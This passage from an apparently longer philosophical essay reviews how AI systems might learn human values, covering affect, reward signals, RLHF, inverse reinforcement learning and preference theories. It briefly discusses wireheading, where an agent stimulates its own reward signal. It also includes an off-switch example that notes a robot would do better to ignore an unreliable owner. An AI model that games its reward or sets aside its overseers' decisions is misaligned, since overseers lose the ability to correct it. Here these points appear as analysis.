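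Sotala could say that the concept of abandoning a parent carries strong negative affect for this man, even if he always goes and so never feels it. The machine would then have to work out how he would feel if he stopped, which is close to Prinz's idea that moral values are dispositions to feel. Byrnes could say that the thought of going must have positive valence, or he wouldn't go. This account covers every duty that anyone acts on, but only because "valence" now means whatever makes a thought lead to action. It covers habits and compulsions equally well, so the machine still needs another way to tell which of them he values.

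The feeling may also be in the past. In a passage Worley quotes, Carruthers allows that goals can lead to action without support from affect, although affect may be needed to adopt them. Perhaps the man wept when he promised his dying mother that he would visit. Twenty years later the promise still guides him, though the emotion has gone. A map of his present affect would leave out this commitment, even though a friend who knew the story would understand it.

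Affect may follow from values rather than explain them. In another passage that Worley quotes, Carruthers argues that believing something to be good can make it feel good, much as expecting a painkiller to work can reduce pain. Suppose a woman reads that a charity saves many lives and begins to feel warmly towards it. Its name now carries positive affect for her, but she values saving lives. If what she read was false, a machine that promoted the charity because of her warm feelings would not serve that value.

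The evidence Sotala cites doesn't settle whether affect or judgement comes first. In one American survey, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after researchers controlled for their general outlook. But anyone who had concluded that reactors were dangerous would probably have disliked the thought of them too. The failed disgust experiments count somewhat against the view that affect comes first, since changing how people felt without changing their reasons barely changed their moral judgements.

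Byrnes has a better argument for putting valence first, which is that a reason moves people only if it connects to something that already matters to them. If someone told you that it's important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops because otherwise the number would be odd, you wouldn't be moved, since you don't care about belt loops. Like Hume's questions about exercise, this example shows that reasons must end somewhere, but not that they end in innate drives.

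### Whether reward is the right target

People learn to like ice cream, sports and particular friends, but the rewards they learn from are largely innate. Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, asks whether machines should aim directly at those rewards. He defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat some things as good and others as bad when learning. Food, sex and some kinds of company count as good, and injury and illness count as bad. Butlin requires that a life scoring highly on the target chosen for machines would be good for the person living it.

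A life full of reward might pass. It would include plenty to eat, little physical suffering, and real friendships, if the rewards of company depend on them. Some researchers think people also find making progress in learning rewarding, which would explain why children explore and play. If they are right, the life would also include knowledge and skill.

Butlin gives three reasons for doubt. In reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside the agent, but a human brain generates its own reward signals. If the agent is only the part of the mind that receives these signals, as the computer scientist Andrew Barto suggests, then electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a perfect life. If pleasure is the reward, Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which gives its users a lifetime of pleasant illusions, could also produce a perfect life. And people may have several learning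 systems with different reward functions, or nothing that properly counts as a reward function.

Sotala's method for unfamiliar outcomes also falls short if the aim is to serve people's values and not just their well-being, because it relies on the reward a person would get from living through those outcomes. A mother may care a great deal about how her children fare after her death, but she will get no reward from it. The method would therefore miss this concern, even though Sotala's map would include it because the thought of her children's future moves her now.

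### Values in the options people consider

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that even a complete record of someone's rewards would leave out some of her values. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish family and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, and feels nothing when she does. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and this leads to different meals than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her old way of life. The argument runs like this:

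1. Nobody can consider every possibility, so people divide them into a few options before they choose.
2. If this division depended only on their present rewards, it would merely reflect their values. A robot that has to escape from hedge mazes needs only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs to know their height.
3. In people, the division also depends on their past values, their culture and general habits of perception.
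4. It therefore contains information about what they value that their present rewards don't.
5. The best explanation is that the way people divide possibilities is part of their valuing.

The evidence for the third step is good, but much of it has little to do with values. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, probably because French tends to use a new verb there. That is a difference in perception or language, and it doesn't suggest a difference in values. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether abandoned values still affect how people divide their options. And if a person's values are what she would stand by on reflection, Masha's question looks more like a habit than a value.

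Even so, a value learner should take account of these divisions. In another of Aronowitz's cases, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single with double panes and picks double, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating would protect them much better but doesn't think of it in the shop. A machine that measured his affection for birds perfectly but offered him only single or double panes would let him buy the wrong windows.

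### A smoker who wants to quit

A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day may crave and enjoy them but wish he could quit, because he wants to see his daughter grow up. What a machine should do for him depends on which definition of values it follows.

| What his values are | What the machine should promote |
|---|---|
| What he chooses | Smoking |
| Concepts with positive affect (Sotala) | Whatever would feel right to him after weighing the pleasure against his dislike of being a smoker |
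| Mammalian emotions, refined by observation (Sarma and Hay) | At first his bond with his daughter, then whatever it learns from watching him |
| Combined valence (Worley) | Whichever life has the highest total, with or without cigarettes |
| What he says he values (Byrnes) | Quitting |
| His innate rewards (the target that Butlin examines) | Smoking if nicotine's effect on his brain counts as reward, and otherwise probably quitting |
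| His rewards and the options he considers (Aronowitz) | Neither, until he resolves his ambivalence |

If a smoker got no pleasure from cigarettes, Sotala could use that lack of liking as evidence that he doesn't value smoking. But this man likes smoking and dislikes being a smoker, so the answer depends on how well the machine predicts what he would think on reflection.

Some invented scores show how Worley's definition could go wrong. If the pleasure of smoking scores +6, the smoker's dislike of being a smoker scores −5, and his brain simply adds them, his present life scores +1. If he quit, he would lose the pleasure but gain some pride, for a total of +4. If the machine made him stop minding that he smokes, he would keep the pleasure without the regret and score +6. Nothing in Worley's formula rules this out, though the smoker would surely object and Sotala's safeguard would forbid it.

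Byrnes can use the same scores to explain why the man keeps smoking. When 80% of his attention is on the taste and 20% on the kind of person he is, the thought of a cigarette scores 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.8, and he lights one. When the proportions are reversed, it scores 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.8, and he doesn't. A machine could therefore help him quit by reminding him of his daughter at the right moment, without changing what he likes.

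Most people would agree that the machine should help him quit. But suppose a woman from a strict family loves to dance, longs to do it, and wishes she could stop because she believes dancing will ruin her health. She would also say she values stopping, and her feelings could match the smoker's exactly. To treat them differently, the machine would need information beyond their affect, namely that cigarettes kill people and dancing doesn't.

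## Feelings as evidence about what a person values

The smoker and the dancer should get different help, which is hard to explain if values consist in feelings. The difference is easier to explain if feelings are only evidence of what people value, because evidence can mislead. The dancer's wish to stop comes from a false belief about her health, so it is poor evidence of what she cares about.

### Discovering what one wants

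People often speak as if they had discovered what they want. For example, a woman might say she thought she wanted to be a chef until she worked in a kitchen. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, build an argument on remarks like this. The woman is saying that she was wrong about herself, not just that one urge has replaced another. So she must have had a belief about her values, and something must have served as evidence against it.

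Evidence about what a person values is hard to identify. An agent could pursue almost any goal whatever the outside world is like, so observing the world doesn't seem to show it what to pursue. But the brain also produces reward signals, which influence what people come to pursue but don't seem to be what people value. Wentworth and Lorell propose that these signals are the evidence. On their account, people use reward to revise their beliefs about their values, as they use sights and sounds to revise their beliefs about the weather.

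People's descriptions of their own past values are unreliable. A woman who says she never really wanted to be a chef may have wanted it and then changed. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) cites research in which people's memories of their past attitudes depended more on their current opinions than on what they used to think, so her memory may be false. Still, someone who expects to love a job and hates it within days has hardly had time to change her values, and she seems to have learned something.

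The argument is about reward signals, which people may not feel. It supports the claim that emotions are evidence about a person's values only if feelings such as enjoyment and disgust reliably accompany those signals, as Wentworth and Lorell assume in their examples.

### Disgust at ant larvae

Their main example is a Mexican dish called escamoles. A diner tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that it is good. Then someone tells her it is made of ant larvae. She pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. When someone else tells her the dish is healthy, her opinion rises again without her feeling anything, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her and decides to give her disgust less weight.

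Some invented numbers show why the last step is reasonable. Suppose that before she feels disgusted, she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she values the dish. The probability of disgust is 0.3 if she values it and 0.9 if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her disgust should lower her estimate to 0.25:

$$P(\text{values it} \mid \text{disgust}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.15}{0.60} = 0.25$$

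Now suppose she learns that she has an inborn aversion to insects, which makes the probability of disgust 0.9 whether or not she values the dish:

$$P(\text{values it} \mid \text{disgust, aversion}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

She may still feel disgusted, but the feeling is no longer evidence that she doesn't value the dish. If she thought it only 50% likely that she had the aversion, the probability of disgust given that she values the dish would be 0.6, halfway between 0.3 and 0.9. Her estimate of the probability that she values the dish would then be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.45) = 0.4.

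Statisticians call this explaining away. Lorell compares it to finding a wet pavement. Rain might have caused it, but learning that the sprinklers were on gives you less reason to think it rained. Wentworth and Lorell say their theory predicts that people who treat feelings as evidence of their values should discount a feeling once they know that something other than their values caused it.

It isn't clear where the diner could get the figures 0.3 and 0.9. A doctor can learn how often a test misses a disease because other tests show who has it, but the diner has no other test of which dishes she values. She can only compare each feeling with her other feelings, choices and opinions, so her conclusion will depend on which of these she trusted to begin with.

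### The puzzle of reward

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx reaches a similar view, which he calls evidentialism. He starts from reward's two roles, teaching the agent and being its goal, and doubts that any one thing in people plays both. Whatever does the teaching should be simple enough to match signals the brain produces innately, while the goal should be something people pursue for its own sake, such as their children's well-being.

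Nativists identify reward with innate signals, which are useful for learning but make a poor goal. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* makes a related criticism of AI research, that value learners conflate reward with value when they represent what a person cares about as a reward function.

The rival view starts from the goal. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature awards animals points, as a video game does, so an animal has to work out for itself how good an outcome is. They suggest that it compares its present state with a desired one, and that reward is the progress it makes:

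$$\text{reward} = \text{old distance from the goal} - \text{new distance from the goal}$$

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its straight-line distance from its goal is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units, and its reward is the amount by which it reduces that distance. One unit of water would reduce the distance to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food would reduce it to √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of 0.53, so the animal should drink first. The same drink would bring a smaller reward if the animal were less thirsty.

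Juechems and Summerfield extend this to goals that people acquire, such as financial security or becoming a lawyer. Once a student has chosen law, studying is rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. They support this idea with an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. vmPFC activity tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance between the numbers of lions and elephants, regardless of the total. But players earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so the game itself gave them a reason to seek balance.

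De Font-Reaulx's main objection is that this view can't explain where the goals come from. People seem to learn new goals, but learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. Juechems and Summerfield recognize this circularity. Evolution can set the target for water, but for ambitions such as becoming a lawyer, they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed". De Font-Reaulx adds that sophisticated goals and simple rewards work very differently. A mathematician may spend decades trying to prove a conjecture and never succeed, while the taste of sugar can correct an expectation within seconds.

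Evidentialism treats innate reward signals as evidence of what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, the quantity that the mind tries to maximise. The signals are separate from that value, just as light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance but isn't the distance itself. In his model, a parameter θ, which the agent never observes, fixes the basic value of every step the agent could take, written $u_\theta$. After each step, the agent receives a signal, updates its beliefs about θ, and estimates how much basic value each course of action will bring. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and basic value are the same.

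The agent doesn't have to use Bayes' rule for this to work. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, with the signal in place of the reward, still reaches the right estimates if the signal is correct on average:

$$E[\text{signal} \mid \text{step}, \theta] = u_\theta(\text{step})$$

Suppose a bowl of lentil soup has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.6 half the time and 1.4 the other half. The errors cancel out and the estimate approaches 1, at least if the agent stores a separate estimate for every situation and gradually lowers its learning rate. But suppose basic value depends on healthy eating while the signal depends on sugar. If the soup has a basic value of 1 and a signal of 0.3, and a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 and a signal of 1, the agent will learn to prefer doughnuts however many meals it eats. Reflection could correct this, since someone who reads that a doughnut contains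 600 calories may want it less before taking a bite.

De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't stimulate its own reward signal, which AI researchers call wireheading. If a button produces a strong signal whatever θ is, the signal is no more informative than the diner's disgust once she knows about her aversion. Pressing the button would raise the signal without giving the agent more of what it values.

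This argument requires an agent with a model of what the button does. A simple temporal-difference learner has no such model. If it presses the button by accident, its estimate of the value of pressing rises, and it is likely to press again. So this learner doesn't need Bayes' rule, but unlike the first agent, it doesn't resist the button. If people learn in both ways, that might explain how a man can know that cigarettes exploit his brain's reward signals and smoke anyway.

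### What the feelings are evidence of

If nothing in the world is valuable in itself, it is unclear what reward signals could be evidence of. De Font-Reaulx answers with the example of Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx likewise takes basic value to be whatever quantity plays a certain role in the mind, moving people more strongly the larger it is. He treats whether anything makes people's estimates of it accurate as a separate question.

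That is a good defence of the theory as psychology. Kurt would presumably refuse a pill that made everything seem holy, so the argument against wireheading doesn't require holiness to exist. But the result about learning does require a fact about how holy a relic is. Without one, no signal can be correct on average about the relic's holiness, and Kurt's estimates have nothing to converge on.

Wentworth and Lorell give a fuller answer in a second essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of a strange object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later, because the idea of a single object summarises the images compactly. On their view, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values summarises her brain's reward signals in the same way.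 They grant that the signals might have no such pattern, in which case a sceptic would be right to deny that people's estimates of their values are about anything.

This also offers a way to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. If pregnancy alters a woman's reward signals for years, the pattern in those signals has changed, and so have her values. An ambitious man who is surprised by his own distaste for crushing a rival may realise that he would have felt it at any time in his life, in which case he has only corrected a belief about his values. Someone who feels a drug rush can blame the drug, just as viewers blame the television if half the screen suddenly turns blue.

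But on this account a person's values depend entirely on the pattern in her reward signals. Although a single feeling can mislead her, the whole pattern can't, because nothing beyond it could show that it was wrong. If her signals have always favoured sugar over health, she values sugar more. On de Font-Reaulx's model, those signals could mislead her all her life. Wentworth moves closer to the constitutive claim in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. After listing things that feel "yummy" to imagine, such as a great night of dancing, he writes, "Those are my values." If whatever triggers the feeling is a value, the feeling can hardly be misleading evidence.

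The pattern may also fit more than one set of values. One commenter on the second essay brings up the rats that avoided salt until they ran short of sodium. The rats' values may have changed, or they may always have valued keeping their bodies in balance. Wentworth and Lorell's test favours whichever description summarises the signals better, which is probably the second. The test is less helpful with drugs. Some users say a drug hijacks them, while others say they love it. Another commenter suspects that people in the first group dislike the thought of themselves taking the drug, perhaps for social reasons, and so treat the craving as an intrusion. If so, two people with much the same signals could disagree about which ones were malfunctions, and the signals might not be enough to determine who was right.

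According to its title, the first essay bridges the gap between "is" and "ought" that Hume described, but its theory does so only in a limited sense. The diner concludes that she values the dish, which is a fact about her, and she would need another premise to conclude that she ought to eat it. The theory does explain how reward could inform someone who already acts on her beliefs about her values. That may be enough for a value learner, because its designers have already decided that it should serve people's values.

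Even as a theory of a person's values, it has trouble with a sadist who enjoys hurting people but refuses to do it. Lorell replies that if the sadist is sure his brain is wired to reward cruelty, his enjoyment is weak evidence that he values it. But parents' affection for their babies probably has an inborn cause too. If an inborn cause were always enough to discount a feeling, parents would have to discount that affection.

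So the sadist needs a reason to discount cruelty that doesn't also apply to affection. He could say that he endorses affection and not cruelty, but then his endorsement determines what he values, as it does for Korsgaard. Wentworth and Lorell could say instead that cruelty fits badly with his other rewards, such as relief when a victim recovers. This implies that a sadist whose other rewards fit his cruelty really does value it. They can accept that, because their theory isn't about goodness. By contrast, feelings present things as good according to the perceptual theory of emotion, and so do desires according to the similar theory that McCormack (2023) discusses.

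### Feelings about an imagined future

When making a decision, people often consult their feelings about things that haven't happened. The nurse had never worked for a medical device company, so whatever she felt about the job was a reaction to what she imagined. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting, and they have found that people make systematic mistakes when they do it.

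In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after learning whether they had won tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to affect their happiness for years. But among people who had already faced it, those who failed to win tenure were about as happy as those who succeeded. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that the wording of such studies exaggerates how wrong people's forecasts are. People predicting their feelings after an event may think the question is about how they will feel about the event, while people reporting their feelings later describe how they feel in general. Forecasts were more accurate when the questions made clear which was meant.

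Read and van Leeuwen describe other mistakes. People expected to tire of a piece of music or a food much sooner than they did. People who had never held a hand in ice water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. In another study, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions took the chocolate much more often than those who had already become curious.

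People can mispredict their feelings without being mistaken about what they value. A widow who expected to grieve forever may be cheerful again after three years, but her recovery doesn't show that her husband mattered less to her than she thought. People adapt to losing things they value, so their feelings long after a loss can be worse evidence of what they valued than the dread they felt beforehand.

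### Choosing next week's snack

Read and van Leeuwen tested whether a passing bodily state affects choices about the future. They offered 200 workers in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. They approached half of the workers just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry, and told each worker which of these two times the snack would arrive. A week later, they let everyone choose again.

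| Hungry when first choosing | Hungry a week later | Unhealthy choice a week ahead | Unhealthy choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | about 92% |
| No | Yes | 56% | about 88% |
| Yes | No | 44% | about 82% |
| No | No | 26% | about 70% |

(The last column follows from the numbers of people who changed their minds.)

People took their future hunger into account. On average, those who would be hungry when the snack arrived chose an unhealthy one about 32 percentage points more often. But being hungry when they chose also added about 20 points, even though that hunger would have passed long before they ate. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, these people failed to explain away a craving that came from an empty stomach. The experimenters varied the time of day, not hunger itself, so tiredness after a day's work may have contributed.

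Read and van Leeuwen attribute the rise in unhealthy choices on the day to the extra weight that people give to immediate pleasure. People who were hungry both times already knew what hunger would feel like, yet most of those who had picked fruit changed their minds. Suppose that an apple is worth 25 when eaten and another 200 later, a chocolate bar is worth 100 when eaten and another 100 later, and people halve the value of any benefit that isn't immediate. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so the apple scores 112.5 and the chocolate 100. On the day, the apple scores 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. People therefore switch to the chocolate, although the benefits of each snack haven't changed.

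If a person's values are what she would stand by on reflection, the choice she makes after lunch for the following week is probably the better evidence of them. Someone who thinks that people reveal what they care about when temptation is in front of them could favor the other choice, since the experiment shows only that the two differ.

### Weather, mood and life satisfaction

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested something very close to explaining away in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They asked 61 students to describe a happy or sad event vividly and then judge how satisfied they were with their lives. They also told some students that the unusual room they were sitting in might affect their mood. Schwarz and Clore later explained that the experiment compared two theories. If a bad mood lowers satisfaction by bringing bad memories to mind, it should do so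 whatever people think caused the mood. If people instead treat their mood as information about their lives, they should ignore it once they can attribute it to the room.

The students who had recalled sad events reported less satisfaction, but not if they could attribute their mood to the room. In a second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported less satisfaction with their lives when it was raining, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Good moods didn't show the same pattern, perhaps because people look harder for an explanation when they feel bad.

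Schwarz and Strack, in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people asked about their well-being form a judgement on the spot from whatever information comes to mind, rather than reporting a stable inner level. If the same were true of values, feelings might have no consistent pattern, and they would then be very weak evidence about what a person values.

The original experiments were small, however. The telephone study had 84 people in six groups of about 14. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found no reliable connection. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues reported nine new tests of the effect of mood, with between 118 and 401 people in each. Most found no significant effect, and the effects found were much smaller than the original ones.

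A wet morning probably doesn't much distort what people say about their lives, which is good news for anyone who relies on those reports. But this also weakens what had looked like the clearest evidence that people treat their feelings as information and discount them when they find another cause. A mood is diffuse, and may have little to do with how someone judges a whole life. Disgust at a plate of larvae has a definite object, so it would allow a fairer test of Wentworth and Lorell's prediction. Researchers could serve the dish to a few hundred people, tell half of them that the aversion to insects is inborn, and see whether that half rates the dish more highly than the others do while feeling just as disgusted.

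## Learning values from choices and from emotional reactions

A diner who learns that her dish is made of ant larvae can feel her own disgust, but a machine has to infer what she values from what it can observe, such as her order, her words and perhaps her facial expression. Most current methods learn from choices and ignore facial expressions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the agent works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour, assumes it was a good way of getting some reward, and tries to infer that reward. A taxi driver who often takes a longer road along the river might be avoiding tolls, traffic or hills, and watching her on many routes would narrow down the possibilities.

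Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. They also showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes. For example, if every outcome were worth 0 to the driver, any route she took would count as optimal. Researchers therefore add requirements, such as that the reward should make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

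People also make slips, and a single wrong turn would mislead a machine that assumed perfect choices. The usual remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice *c* is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here *U*(*c*) is how much the person can expect to get from *c*, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. If the river road is worth 1 more to the driver than the motorway, she takes it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, she chooses at random.

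The driver in these models behaves as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what it is. The paper proves that a human who acts just as she would alone could play this game better. For instance, a cook with a robot helper might put a pan away slowly and in full view so that the robot learns where it goes.

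Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this work. For example, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 exemplary answers, half for adults and half for children. A simple classifier learned to distinguish these from a smaller model's answers by eight properties, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The more likely an answer was to be exemplary, according to the classifier, the higher its reward.

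After learning to imitate the exemplary answers, the smaller model beat its original version in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 86%. When the researchers instead trained it to maximise its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the figure fell to 74%. The examples evidently contained information, missing from the scores, about how to balance these properties. But other language models supplied both the examples and the verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would recover a person's values.

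### Human feedback and the Bradley–Terry formula

Few people could write an ideal answer to every question, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score.
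4. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The third step needs a rule that connects choices to scores. Most developers use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. If *r*(*A*) is the score of answer *A*, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

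Suppose people prefer *A* to *B* in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so *A* must score ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more than *B*. If they also prefer *B* to a third answer, *C*, 75% of the time, then *A* scores 2.2 more than *C*. The formula predicts that they will prefer *A* to *C* with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the predictions. The scores would also be the same whether three-quarters of the raters always prefer *A* or every rater prefers it three times in four.

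A formula like this can predict choices well and still misrepresent how people make them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) studied choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. If such a person prefers a patient with two children to a patient with none, a model that adds up weighted features might add value for each child. It would then predict that she prefers a patient with four children to a patient with one, although she regards them as equal. The paper's model first applies a learned rule to each feature, such as "any or none", and then combines the results. It predicted choices at least as well as earlier models, but it can't show whether she thinks the number of children is irrelevant or was just saving effort.

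### Whether preferences can stand for values

Smart and colleagues found that 79% of 94 alignment papers didn't say what values are, 82% used preferences to represent them, and 87% used utility maximisation, which treats alignment as getting the highest total on some measure of what people want. The sample's bias towards work on human feedback partly explains the 87%, since RLHF is designed to maximise a score. The papers also date from 2016 to 2024, so newer work may differ. Still, 53% treated values as unchanging, and 77% of the papers that used human raters didn't say how many there were.

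Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this approach is wrong to start from preferences, because people construct them from their values and reasons. A ranking of two options gives the machine only the result of that process. Like Sotala, whose proposed learner would look for what lies behind a preference, they think a machine needs to know a person's reasons in order to handle new cases.

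They also argue that some options can't be ranked. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she is likely to be poor and a richer one without political freedom. Suppose she and others like her are torn, and they split evenly when forced to choose. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the two countries equal scores. If the richer country then offers her another £100 a year, its score should rise above the other's, but she may be just as torn as before. The problem starts when researchers collect the data, because they usually require a choice, a practice that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes. Adding a "cannot compare" button might not solve it because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, people would have to distinguish options they can't compare from options they are unsure about or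 like equally.

Time causes further difficulties. A reward that a machine adds up moment by moment can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise, because that value depends on what someone said earlier. Engineers can include the promise in the description of the present situation, but only if they think to do so. Preferences also change, and some are deeper than others. *Constructive Alignment* observes that when a person's immediate wants conflict with her long-term commitments, the goal of satisfying "her preferences" doesn't specify which a machine should follow.

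Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant or tutor. A student may prefer to be given the answers to her homework, but a good tutor explains how to find them. The proposal handles this case better than preference satisfaction does. But as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out, it doesn't remove hard choices, because a tutor's standards can also conflict without anyone being able to rank them. People also still have to judge what a good tutor does, so developers will need something like preference data to learn the standards.

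There is also a good case for learning from preferences. Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can't write down everything they care about, and that a capable machine with a fixed, slightly wrong objective would be dangerous. He proposes that machines aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot assigns a plan a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to its owner and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and the owner stops the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

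If Russell's "preferences" include everything a person would care about on reflection, then Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint that preferences leave out values is much weaker. But a click or a choice between two answers is then only weak evidence of those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward from preferences is appropriate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade comfort against time. They object to using it for an assistant that helps someone with her whole life.

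A preference is also at least the person's own. A machine that sets her choice aside in favour of her deeper values has to conclude that the choice was a mistake. Likewise, in the example of the robot and its plan, the robot does better by waiting for the owner's decision only if she is a good judge. If she allowed or stopped plans at random, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

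### Telling a goal from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't show whether someone has made a mistake. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her behaviour π:

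$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation rules out no reward function at all. The smoker's behaviour, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

| What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To smoke | He does whatever gets him what he wants |
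| To stay healthy | He gives in to cravings |
| Nothing | He lights up out of reflex |
| Above all, not to smoke | He always does the opposite of what he wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the last description, absurd as it seems, by preferring simple descriptions, as scientists often do with absurd theories. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that specifies a person's wants and planner only has to apply the planner to the wants to produce her behaviour, so no description of her can be much simpler than a description of her behaviour. But adding a few lines to a program for her behaviour, such as "she wants to do exactly this", turns it into a description like the first or third. These empty descriptions are about as simple as any can be. A few more lines can also reverse both the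 wants and the planner in the true description, which gives the opposite goals and the same behaviour.

They argue, but don't prove, that the true description is more complicated than the empty ones. The true description would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. It would also have to specify which choices count as errors, and people disagree about that.

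Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't derive these from observation. They call these normative assumptions and present the need for them as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is loose, since what someone wants is a fact about her, but in both cases the conclusion requires a premise that doesn't come from the observations.

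Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the promising assumption that people make sensible use of their limited time and brainpower. A machine could then reject the hypothesis that a man always does the opposite of what he wants, because that would waste both. It could also give more weight to decisions that people make slowly. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can do this well in practice, and note that it may require assuming that people's goals resemble evolution's. But they don't claim that value learning is hopeless. People agree fairly often about when someone has made a mistake, so they must already share many of the assumptions needed to infer values from choices. Language models have probably absorbed some of these assumptions from human writing, in which people often call each other's choices foolish.

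Another way to tell which goal explains a choice is to look at how the person reached it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that only one very unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could see the procedure she used to decide and knew what its parts stood for, we could tell which goal she had.

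Usually we can't, but we could watch her face when Bob turns over his cards.

### What a sigh adds

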